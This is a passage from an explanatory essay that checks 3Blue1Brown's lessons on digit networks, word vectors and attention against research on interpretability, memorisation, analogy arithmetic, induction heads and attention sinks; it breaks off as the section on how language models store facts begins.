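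Astra designed the network much as Sanderson's story suggests. Its first layer detected ink in certain regions, strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and its second layer compared these with several variants of each digit. Three attempts scored 55.7, 47.2 and 46.0 percent, against about 10 percent for guessing. The networks recognised 74 to 86 percent of the 0s and 1s but only 17 to 23 percent of the 9s. To check that Astra was not reciting a network from its training data, the researchers also asked for a classifier of digits rotated by 90 degrees. The average score was almost the same.

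| Classifier | Parameters | Test accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights written by GPT-6 Astra, 784-32-32-10 | 26,506 | 49.6% | Goworek and colleagues |
| Closest average image of each digit | – | 82.0% | Goworek and colleagues |
| Linear model, no hidden layer | 7,850 | about 90% | *Deep Learning for Physicists* |
| Trained, 784-13-11-10 | 10,479 | 95.2% | *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* |
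| Trained, 784-16-16-10 | 13,002 | about 96% | 3Blue1Brown |
| Trained, 784-32-32-10 | 26,506 | 96.7% | Goworek and colleagues |
| Convolutional networks | varies | above 99% | *Deep Learning for Physicists* |

Strokes and loops chosen by design carry information about digits, but in this experiment they did worse than comparing each image with ten average images. The experiment tested only one language model's guesses about handwriting, and a person who could adjust the weights while looking at examples would presumably do better. It was also part of a three-day project whose code nobody has independently reviewed.

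One advantage of hand-set networks is that people can read them. Astra also wrote a network that plays Breakout, in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two language models translated it into a short program that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states the researchers tried. A network trained on the game used nearly all its weights, most of them small. The tidy units in the explainer are more typical of a hand-designed network than of one trained by gradient descent.

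### What small digit classifiers learn

A classifier may not need to learn anything in its first layer. *HalfNet* (2026) describes a digit network with 64 hidden neurons that achieves good accuracy even though its first-layer weights stay at their random initial values and training adjusts only the connections to the ten outputs. Each hidden neuron computes a random mixture of pixels, and with enough mixtures the output layer can find a weighting that separates the digits. Training the hidden neurons improves accuracy further, but high accuracy alone doesn't show that they have learned anything meaningful.

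Researchers who train the first layer and examine it tend to find information spread across neurons. In the 64-neuron network of *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026), each digit depends on its own combination of features distributed over several neurons, with some features counting as evidence for the digit and others against it. Looking at one neuron at a time, as the video does, could therefore miss a pattern that the neurons produce together.

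Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found a way to look for such patterns. They replaced the usual non-linear function with a multiplication, so each hidden neuron computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them. If the two sums are x + y and x − y, the neuron outputs x² − y². A digit's total score is then a sum of squares, each multiplied by a positive or negative factor. The directions that are squared are eigenvectors of a matrix that one can calculate from the weights alone. In the example above, the directions are the x-axis with a factor of 1 and the y-axis with a factor of −1.

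For digits, each direction can be drawn as an image, and many of these images resemble what Sanderson had hoped for. The two most important positive directions for the 5 respond to its horizontal top stroke at two different heights, and the next two respond to its lower part. The negative directions respond to features a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve at the top right. Only a small share of the 512 directions mattered much for each digit. The most important ones were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, so they are unlikely to be accidents of the random starting values.

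The strokes depended heavily on how the researchers trained the network. They got clean strokes by adding random noise to the training images. Without noise, the most important directions concentrated on a few pixels near the border. These pixels are rarely bright, so their weights reflect only a handful of images. Pearce and colleagues then hand-built patterns that changed only border pixels lit in fewer than 1 percent of the images, and these patterns made the network misclassify digits. Its accuracy on normal test images did not reveal this weakness.

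Sanderson's network might have looked different if he had trained it with noise. The 2024 result does not directly test this, because its method does not apply to his network, which uses ordinary neurons and a second hidden layer.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to three layers and a harder dataset, photographs of street numbers. The network reached about 85 percent accuracy, compared with 23 percent for a linear model. Its first set of patterns included edge detectors, but also blurry versions of whole digits, which would be expected only at the end if the layers built up from edges to digits. The first two layers mostly added these patterns together without multiplying them, and the last layer did most of the combining. Extra depth made little difference to accuracy, with a one-layer version scoring 83.8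 percent and a four-layer version 86.5. These are preliminary results on one small network, but they suggest that even when edges appear, the layers needn't build up from edges to loops to digits.

### Memorising random labels

At the end of the chapter 2 video, Lisha Li, who wrote her doctorate on the theory of deep learning, describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that the labels no longer had anything to do with the images' content. The network still learned to give every training image its shuffled label. Sanderson asks whether minimising the cost function finds any structure in images or just memorises them. The written lesson omits this discussion, and Wellesley College's assignment cuts it off.

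The experiment matches one in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. One of the networks tested was of the same plain type as Sanderson's, with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. With random labels, it fitted 100 percent of the training images but got only 10.5 percent of new ones right, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, it again fitted all the training images and got about 52 percent of new ones right. The training score was the same in both cases, so it could not show which network had learned something general.

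Li adds that a later paper found that the training curve fell slowly with random labels but soon dropped steeply with true ones. Zhang and colleagues agree that random labels take longer to fit, but they describe the delay as a small constant factor, which sounds like a smaller difference than Li describes.

Sanderson's digit network has learned something general about the images rather than simply memorising them, though it hasn't learned the parts that people would name. It gets 96 percent of new images right, and pure memorisation would leave it near 10 percent. It also has only 13,002 parameters for 60,000 training images, or one for every 4.6 images, while Zhang's plain networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million, more than twenty for each image. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n images with d pixels each.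 For MNIST that is 2 × 60,000 + 784 = 120,784, over nine times what the digit network has. A smaller network might also be able to do this, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

Neural networks do more than memorise even when their training labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on a new task with different images. In some set-ups the earlier training helped, which means the networks had learned properties of the images although the labels carried no information. In others it hurt because the later layers had specialised too much.

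It is still an open problem why very large networks do well on new data when they could have memorised their training data. Classical theory guarantees a small gap between training and test performance if the set of functions a network could represent is limited enough, but for large networks that set is too big for the guarantee to be useful. Many researchers reply that training tends to find simple solutions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, while the newer accounts rely on properties of a single trained network, such as small weights, which no theorem links to good performance on new data. They argue that calling such a network "simple" makes an unproven assumption sound like an established principle.

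## Word vectors and the "king minus man plus woman" example

The digit network could take pixel brightnesses directly, but a language model first has to turn text into numbers. *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), the written version of chapter 5 of 3Blue1Brown's series, explains how a transformer does this. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Its first matrix, the embedding matrix, has one column for each token, and that column is the token's embedding.

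GPT-3, the OpenAI model Sanderson uses for his parameter counts, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each with 12,288 numbers. Its embedding matrix therefore has 617,558,016 parameters, about 0.35 percent of the model's 175 billion. The model learns them during training, as it does the rest.

### Why a direction can carry meaning

The effect of training is easiest to see in simpler models that produce only word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two such models from Google, now known as word2vec. One of them, skip-gram, takes a word from a text and uses its vector to predict the words up to ten places before and after it. "Dog" and "cat" often appear near the same words, so similar vectors give good predictions for both.

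Similar neighbours explain why related words end up close together, but not why the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen". *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) gives a reason for a common version of skip-gram. The model keeps a second vector for each word, its context vector, for when the word appears as a neighbour. After ideal training, the dot product of one word's vector with another's context vector equals the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than chance would predict, minus a constant.

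Suppose "she" is eight times as likely to appear near "woman" as near "man", and eight times as likely to appear near "queen" as near "king". Then the dot product of the vector for "woman" with the context vector of "she" is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 higher than the dot product for "man", and the difference between "queen" and "king" is the same. If the two ratios match for every word in the vocabulary, woman − man and queen − king have the same dot product with every context vector. The two differences must then be the same vector, provided the context vectors span the whole space.

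### From 2013 to the video

The king example comes from *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), in which Mikolov, Yih and Zweig of Microsoft Research studied the vectors inside neural language models. They found that each relation, such as male to female, had a characteristic offset, the difference between the two word vectors. The paper's abstract describes the result of King − Man + Woman as "very close to" Queen. Mikolov and colleagues repeat the example in the word2vec paper and call Queen the closest word. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, another 2013 paper on skip-gram, adds that Madrid − Spain + France is closer to Paris than to any other word.

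To measure this, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions of fourteen types, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" Only the exact expected word counted as correct. With vectors of 640 numbers, skip-gram correctly answered 55 percent of the questions about meaning and 59 percent of those about grammar. Vectors from an older recurrent language model scored 9 and 36 percent. The search for each answer discards the input words, which the paper mentions in brackets.

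Sanderson illustrates the idea with a small word-vector model. In the video of *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, he tells viewers that the model is not a transformer. He presents the king example as a classic, then adds, "At least, kind of." In his model, "queen" was a little farther away than the difference between "woman" and "man" would suggest, presumably because people don't use "queen" simply as a feminine version of "king". Family relations worked better. He gives this caveat within seconds of the claim, whereas the correction about edges and loops came a video later. But the lesson doesn't mention that the usual search for the nearest word excludes the input words.

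### The arithmetic with three coordinates

A toy example shows how much depends on this rule. Each word below has three coordinates. The first is high for royal words, the second is negative for male words and positive for female ones, and the third covers everything else. "Queen" has a second coordinate of 0 and a higher third coordinate than "king", as it might if the word often referred to a chess piece, a bee or the rock band.

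The calculation is king − man + woman = (14, −2, 5) − (5, −2, 14) + (5, 2, 14) = (14, 2, 5). The answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to this result. Its dot product with the vector for "queen" is 14 × 12 + 2 × 0 + 5 × 9 = 213. Every vector in the example has length 15, so the cosine similarity is 213 / 225 ≈ 0.95.

| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to (14, 2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
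| king | (14, −2, 5) | 0.96 |
| queen | (12, 0, 9) | 0.95 |
| princess | (11, 2, 10) | 0.92 |
| prince | (11, −2, 10) | 0.89 |
| woman | (5, 2, 14) | 0.64 |
| man | (5, −2, 14) | 0.60 |
| bread | (0, 0, 15) | 0.33 |

The word nearest to king − man + woman is "king". The standard procedure removes "king", "man" and "woman" from the candidates and then returns "queen". For "prince", no words need to be removed, because prince − man + woman is exactly (11, 2, 10), the vector for "princess".

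Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the search is equivalent to combining three word similarities. A candidate's score is its similarity to "king", plus its similarity to "woman", minus its similarity to "man". "Queen" scores 0.95 + 0.83 − 0.83, so in this example the two gendered words cancel out, and "queen" is simply the nearest neighbour of "king".

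Levy and Goldberg also proposed multiplying the similarities to "king" and "woman" and dividing by the similarity to "man", so that one large term cannot dominate.

### How often the input words win

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested whether the offset helps find the answer. He used the 2013 questions and three sets of skip-gram vectors trained on web text and Wikipedia, which differed in how many neighbouring words the model had to predict. When he allowed every word as an answer, including those in the question, the search returned the third word of the question (the "king" position) in 93 percent of cases and the second (the "woman" position) in 5 percent, so at most about 2 percent of the answers could have been correct.

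Linzen then put the exclusion rule back and compared the arithmetic with methods that ignore part of the question. One returns the nearest neighbour of the third word without using the first two. For plurals it was right 70 percent of the time, because "bananas" is close to "banana" whatever the offset. Over all the questions, with vectors trained on a context of five words either side, the arithmetic scored 0.60, 0.36 more than the nearest-neighbour method. So the offset contributes to accuracy, but the 0.60 score overstates how much.

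He also reversed the questions. A consistent offset from city to state should work equally well backwards, but accuracy on US cities fell from 0.69 to 0.17. Cities in the same state cannot have equal offsets to it unless their vectors are identical. For common capitals, where each country has only one, accuracy still fell from 0.90 to 0.53.

Linzen argues that building the exclusion rule into the solver makes its success weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged, while agreeing that no sensible person would answer "king." The argument seems right, since the claim was about the vectors.

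If the word vectors have equal length, we can calculate when the arithmetic should succeed unaided. Let s be the step from "man" to "woman" and t the step from "king" to "queen". The result is closer to "queen" than to "king" only if the cosine similarity of s and t exceeds |t| / (2|s|), where the bars denote length. For steps of equal length the threshold is 0.5, so they must point within 60 degrees of each other. In the toy example the similarity is 0.41, below the threshold of 0.61.

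*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) also concludes that, for real word vectors, the arithmetic fails because the offsets in the tested pairs are not similar enough, not because they are short. In 300 dimensions, chance typically gives a similarity of about 0.06, so a similarity of 0.41 between two pairs' offsets would be strong evidence that the pairs share a gender direction, but the arithmetic could still fail.

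Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, also found that the arithmetic did better when the correct answer was already near the starting word. This held for both word2vec and GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors. The researchers doubt that a perfect model would represent every linguistic relation as an offset, because the relations may be too complex.

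### Doctors, nurses and programmers

The exclusion rule matters more when researchers use analogies as evidence of prejudice. The title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) made one such analogy famous. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) changed the standard programs so that they could return the input words, and ran them on vectors trained on Google News. Accuracy on the 2013 questions fell from 0.74 to 0.21, and from 0.75 to 0.47 with Levy and Goldberg's multiplication method. The drop is smaller than Linzen's, probably because the vectors were trained on different text.

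The answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" was "homemaker" with the rule and "computer programmer" without it. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" was "nurse" with the rule and "doctor" without it. With the rule, the search could not have returned "doctor", however fair the vectors were.

Other choices also changed the answers. The 2016 paper used a different formula, which compares the direction of two offsets and rejects pairs that are too far apart, and considered only the 50,000 most frequent words. That limit excluded "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th. When Nissim and colleagues varied the vocabulary size and the permitted distance, they got "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" and "gynecologist" as answers for "doctor". They also describe a research group that accidentally reversed its query and still found an analogy that seemed to confirm the bias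 it was looking for.

Nissim and colleagues argue that analogies are a poor test for bias in word vectors, particularly when the researcher picks the question and then picks from the list of answers. They don't dispute that word vectors contain human biases, and they cite other methods that detect them.

### When the arithmetic should hold

The theory also predicts which analogies should work. The four words must form a parallelogram, which means that they lie in one plane, that the distance from "king" to "queen" equals the distance from "man" to "woman", and that the distance from "king" to "man" equals the distance from "queen" to "woman".

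Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the distance between two word vectors depends only on a quantity they call csPMI. This is the logarithm of the product of two probabilities, that of finding the first word near the second and that of finding the second near the first. An analogy therefore holds exactly when the word pairs on opposite sides of the parallelogram have equal csPMI and the four word vectors lie in a plane.

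The idealised conditions are strict, since the vectors have to reproduce the co-occurrence statistics perfectly and every word must be equally likely to appear near itself. The current version of the paper states these assumptions more explicitly than the published one. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that small errors matter little in practice, because the search succeeds as long as the right word is nearest, and errors are smaller for pairs that occur together often.

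Their results on the 2013 questions fit this. Common countries and their capitals appeared together a median of 3,436.5 times in Wikipedia, and analogies between these pairs reached 95.4 percent accuracy. Countries and their currencies appeared together a median of 19 times, and accuracy was 9.2 percent. Across the fourteen types of analogy, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. Words with several meanings also cause problems because each vector blends all the uses of its word, even when the analogy makes sense to a reader, as in "open is to closed as high is to low."

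These experiments support the account of which relations the arithmetic works for. They do not answer Linzen's criticism, because the standard procedure Ethayarajh and colleagues describe also excludes the input words.

A related theory starts from each word's long list of co-occurrence statistics. Analogies hold approximately in these lists. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) notes that a linear map preserves sums and differences, so analogies would survive if training compressed the lists linearly. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) checked whether word2vec does this and found correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.8 for the ten thousand most frequent words, but left open whether that is linear enough for analogies to survive.

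### Directions without the arithmetic

Interpretability researchers usually work with the linear representation hypothesis, which says that language models represent many properties of their input as directions in their activations. This doesn't require the parallelogram. If the hypothesis holds, a dot product with a property's direction recovers the property's strength, as it did for French in the two-neuron example, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activations should change that strength. The hypothesis is plausible for transformers because the linear map into each layer can detect such a property with a single dot product. That makes directions convenient for the model, but it doesn't prove that models learn to represent every property this way.

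In the lesson's best example, Sanderson subtracts the vector for "cat" from the vector for "cats" and takes the dot product of the resulting direction with the vectors for other words. Plural nouns consistently scored higher than singular ones, and the scores increased from "one" through "four". This method doesn't search for the nearest word, so the exclusion rule cannot affect the result. But a few words in one small model are only a demonstration. A proper test would need many pairs and new words, as with any linear probe.

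A property can be easy to read from a vector even when vector arithmetic gives the wrong answer. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle with a radius of 1. The dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the other days, so a simple threshold identifies Monday. But adding the difference between Tuesday and Monday to Thursday's vector doesn't give Friday. The result is closest to Thursday, or to Wednesday if the input words are excluded, because the step from one day to the next points in a different direction at each point on the circle.

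Learners can therefore keep the idea that many properties are linearly readable, but they should test each property separately and stop thinking of meanings as adding and subtracting like numbers. A Quanta Magazine article offers a better picture by comparing embeddings to a map rather than a dictionary.

The embedding is also only the starting point for what a transformer computes about a token. In Sanderson and Sun's example, the tokenizer splits "cleverest" into "cle", "ve" and "rest", and none of these starts with a vector that means "cleverest". The vector for "king" also starts out the same whether the text is about chess or Macbeth, and it represents a murderous Scottish king only after later layers add information from the surrounding words. Finding out what a model represents about a particular king requires examining the activations in those layers, because the embedding matrix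 has only one column for "king".

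## 3Blue1Brown's account of attention

Attention layers bring information from earlier words into each token's vector. *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), the written version of chapter 6, explains the calculation with the phrase "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest." The vectors for "fluffy" and "blue" should change the vector for "creature" so that it represents a fluffy blue creature. The lesson begins with a single attention head, one of many that run in parallel in each layer.

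### One head, step by step

The query matrix turns each token's vector into a much shorter vector, the query. Sanderson imagines each noun asking, "Hey, are there any adjectives sitting in front of me?" The key matrix turns each token's vector into a key of the same length as the query. He compares the key to a possible answer. The dot product of a query and a key is the score for that pair of tokens.

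Suppose the whole text is "fluffy blue creature", each query and key has four numbers, and the query for "creature" is (2, 1, 0, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fluffy | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| blue | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| creature | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The last column comes from softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by the total, 11.11.

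The lesson explains the division by the square root of the key length only as a help to numerical stability. The effect can be calculated for GPT-3, whose keys have 128 numbers. If the numbers in queries and keys vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, their dot products have a standard deviation of √128 ≈ 11.3. Two scores that differ by 11.3 produce weights that differ by a factor of about 80,000, so an untrained head would give nearly all its weight to one token. Softmax barely responds to small changes in that range, so the gradients would be close to zero. After the division, the same two scores differ by 1 and their weights by a factor of 2.7.

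The value matrix turns each token's vector into a value vector, and the head adds a weighted sum of these value vectors to the vector of the token being updated. If the value vectors are (1, 0) for "fluffy", (0, 1) for "blue" and (0, 0) for "creature", the head adds 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) = (0.67, 0.24) to the vector for "creature".

Attention also uses masking to keep information from flowing from later tokens to earlier ones. During training, the model predicts the next token after every position at once, so it must predict "creature" from "fluffy blue". If the vector for "blue" could draw on "creature", it would contain the answer. The model therefore sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before it applies softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. If "blue" has a score of 1 for "fluffy" and 0 for itself, its weights are 0.73 for "fluffy", 0.27 for itself and 0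 for "creature". The first token, "fluffy", can draw only on itself, so that weight is always 1.

The head's attention pattern is the table of weights for every pair of tokens. It has one row and one column per token, so a text twice as long needs a table four times as large. Sanderson gives this as one reason long texts are computationally demanding for language models.

### Where 58 billion parameters come from

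GPT-3's token vectors have 12,288 numbers and its queries and keys 128, so the query and key matrices have 12,288 × 128 parameters each. A value matrix that mapped long vectors directly to long vectors would need 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944. Designers avoid this by splitting it into two matrices, one that shrinks the vector to 128 numbers and one that expands the result again. All four matrices are then the same size:

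- One matrix: 12,288 × 128 = 1,572,864
- One head: 4 × 1,572,864 = 6,291,456
- One attention layer with 96 heads: 603,979,776
- All 96 layers: 57,982,058,496

A single attention head in GPT-3 has nearly 500 times as many parameters as the whole digit network. The attention layers have 58 billion parameters, a third of GPT-3's total. Most of the rest are in the MLP layers, which chapter 7 covers.

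### What the lesson marks as invented

The calculation is accurate for GPT-3, and Sanderson is much more careful about his example here than he was about edges and loops in the digit video. He tells the reader during the explanation that the nouns-and-adjectives example "is made up", and that what a real head does is much harder to parse. He writes "Who knows" about what the query matrix does with words that aren't nouns. He repeats the warning when he introduces layers with many heads.

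The lesson's vocabulary can confuse someone who moves on to research papers. Sanderson and Sun write that the embedding of "fluffy" attends to that of "creature", but researchers use the verb the other way round. For Elhage and colleagues, the later token attends back to the earlier one, so "creature" attends to "fluffy". The lesson also gives each query a column, while papers usually give it a row. A learner who misses both differences will read a published attention pattern backwards. The learner can check the layout by finding the half of the table that masking sets to zero, where the key's token comes later than the query's.

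A head that only passed adjectives to nouns, as in the example, would be unusual, but heads in real models do behave in broadly similar ways. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a 2019 analysis of BERT, a Google model that lets each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Some of BERT's heads linked verbs to their direct objects and others linked nouns to their determiners, such as "the", with over 75 percent accuracy. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads in small language models that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and verb forms.

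### Where a head reads and what it copies

Sanderson coined the names "value down" and "value up" for the two halves of the value matrix. Papers call them the value matrix and the output matrix, and often describe stacking the results of all the heads and multiplying them by one large output matrix. This is efficient to compute, but it hides that each head has its own part of the output matrix. McCormick (2025) comments that the output matrix belongs with the value vectors. The lesson presents it this way from the start, which is good preparation for interpretability research.

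Elhage and colleagues go further and treat a head as two largely independent circuits. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines the tokens a head attends to. The output and value matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what a token contributes if the head attends to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, uses the same division to classify heads by role.

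The separation between the QK and OV circuits explains some odd errors. Elhage and colleagues examined models with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, and found heads that raised the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". These heads also made "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's output doesn't depend on the attending word, so one head cannot distinguish the two phrases.

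### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-studied kind of attention head. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next token. It needs help from a head in an earlier layer:

1. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "sat" now includes the fact that "cat" came before it.
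2. In a later layer, the second "cat" produces a query that matches the keys of tokens that follow "cat", and the induction head gives most of its weight to "sat".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "sat", which raises its probability.

In Sanderson's example, the key of "fluffy" matches because of the word itself, whereas in an induction head, "sat" matches because of the word before it, regardless of its own meaning. This is why the mechanism requires at least two layers. Someone who looked only at the previous-token head's pattern would see that it always attends one step back but would miss its purpose.

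*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's probability. Random tokens make this a strict test because the head cannot rely on which words usually go together.

Olsson and colleagues also suggest that induction heads could account for most in-context learning, the ability to make better predictions as the text gets longer. They measured this ability as the difference between a model's loss on the 500th token and on the 50th. They followed 34 models through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing a head each time to see the effect. Induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period when in-context learning suddenly improved. For small models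 without MLP layers, the ablations show that the heads cause most of the effect. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that something else could explain it.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence for somewhat larger models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models had to predict artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance. The largest did much worse but still beat chance, so it presumably had another way to solve part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. However, the task suited induction heads, and models might depend on them less when predicting ordinary text.

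In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how training produces induction heads in a simplified transformer. They proved that training could change the parameters in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these accounted for the induction head's appearance. The time it took to appear grew with the square of the text length.

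### One head, one job?

Researchers have named many other roles. *HydraHead* (2026) summarises work that identified heads specialised in position, grammar and rare words, and found that most of the remaining heads could be removed with almost no loss of quality. It also cites a study of how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object, as in completing "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The study traced this narrow task to 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) adds successor heads, which handle ordered series such as the days of the week, and iteration heads, which take part in reasoning over several steps.

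These results fit Sanderson's suggestion that each type of update has its own query, key and value matrices, but a head doesn't have to correspond to one type of update. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tests this on transformers trained on artificial sequences whose correct calculation the researchers knew in advance. The sequences required several independent updates, which the models represented in perpendicular directions. But the heads did not have to handle one update each, because only their combined contribution affects the result. A head that seems to make no sense may therefore perform parts of several calculations.

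### What a bright cell shows

Attention patterns usually appear as heat maps in which a brighter cell means a larger weight. Each cell gives only the weight that one head assigned to one token at one position, and GPT-3 has 9,216 heads, so a bright cell alone does not show what the model "thought about" when it chose its next word. Readers may conclude that it does, because the lesson describes the weights as showing how relevant one word is to another. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), the maps also seemed interpretable partly because they look similar to human reading patterns.

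The weight also doesn't show how much information the head moved. In the three-token example, suppose the value vector for "fluffy" had a length of 0.1 and the one for "blue" had a length of 5. The cell for "fluffy" would be almost three times as bright as the cell for "blue", yet "fluffy" would contribute a vector of length 0.07 and "blue" one of length 1.2. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector before displaying a pattern.

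In later layers, the word labelling a cell also becomes an unreliable guide to the information at that position. Sanderson gives the example of a mystery novel that ends with "Therefore the murderer was". To predict the name, the vector at "was" must contain clues from the whole book by the last layer. If a head in a late layer attended strongly to that position, the heat map would show a bright cell labelled "was", although the word itself hardly mattered.

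### Attention to the first token

The most common bright cell in a large model's attention grid is often the least informative. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that in a typical prompt, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B placed almost 80 percent of its attention on the first token, which is usually just a marker for the beginning of the text. About 80 percent of the model's heads had a strong attention sink, a token that attracts much of the attention without carrying much meaning.

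A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Barbero and colleagues show this with a head in Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the first token, whose value vector is the shortest, so the head adds almost nothing. A bright cell at the first token therefore means that this head is inactive. Induction heads also attend to the first token when there is no earlier copy of the current one.

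The first token suits this purpose because of masking. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, every later token can attend to it, but it never receives information from any other token.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep the model from mixing its tokens too much, since many rounds of averaging would make all the vectors alike. They changed one word of a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they left out the first token. Part of this difference might come from giving the model a text without its usual beginning. But they also predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both.

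Some researchers dispute that sinks do nothing. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis of models that process both images and text, according to which the first token contains structured information about the whole input that influences the output. Determining whether a bright first cell means that a head is inactive requires measuring the length of the vector that head moves.

### Is attention an explanation?

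Researchers argued about this before transformers became dominant. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested mostly LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

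Neither was consistently true. On film reviews, the correlation between the attention weights and a measure based on gradients was only about 0.37, where 1 means an identical ranking of words. For a simpler model that averaged the words, it was about 0.65. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that favoured "was" and got practically the same prediction. Shuffling the review's weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

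Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the constructed weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the model unchanged, so a trained model might never produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one valid explanation among several. They managed to train complete models that made the same predictions with different attention weights, but these weights differed less from the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had constructed.

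They then gave both sets of weights to a simple network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the ordinary weights contained information about which words mattered. On news articles, however, a model forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960, against 0.964 with normal attention, so the weights made too little difference there to explain much.

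Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which a person finds convincing, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. They concede that their results should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention. Checking a model for hidden reasoning requires a faithful explanation, so Jain and Wallace's warning holds for that purpose, even though their constructed weights exaggerated the problem. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to end soon.

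Neither experiment used a transformer, where the heads also build on one another. Elhage and colleagues consider attention patterns straightforward to interpret when heads act alone, as in their one-layer models, but not when one head's output changes where another attends. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* recommends using the patterns to form hypotheses and testing these with ablations. For example, if there is a bright cell between "creature" and "fluffy", a researcher can set that weight to zero and check whether the model's predictions change, which would show that the connection mattered. If they don't change, another head may have supplied the same information, so the researcher has to remove several heads together before ruling the connection out.

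## 3Blue1Brown on how a language model might store facts

When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the sport has to come from the model's parameters, because the prompt doesn't contain it. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson, 2024), the written version of chapter 7, explains how an MLP layer could supply it.

The lesson assumes that three nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream represent the first name Michael, the last name Jordan and basketball. It also assumes that an earlier attention layer has copied "Michael" into the vector at the token "Jordan", so that this vector has a dot product of 1 with each of the two name directions.

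### One neuron for one person

The MLP layer then processes the vector in three steps:

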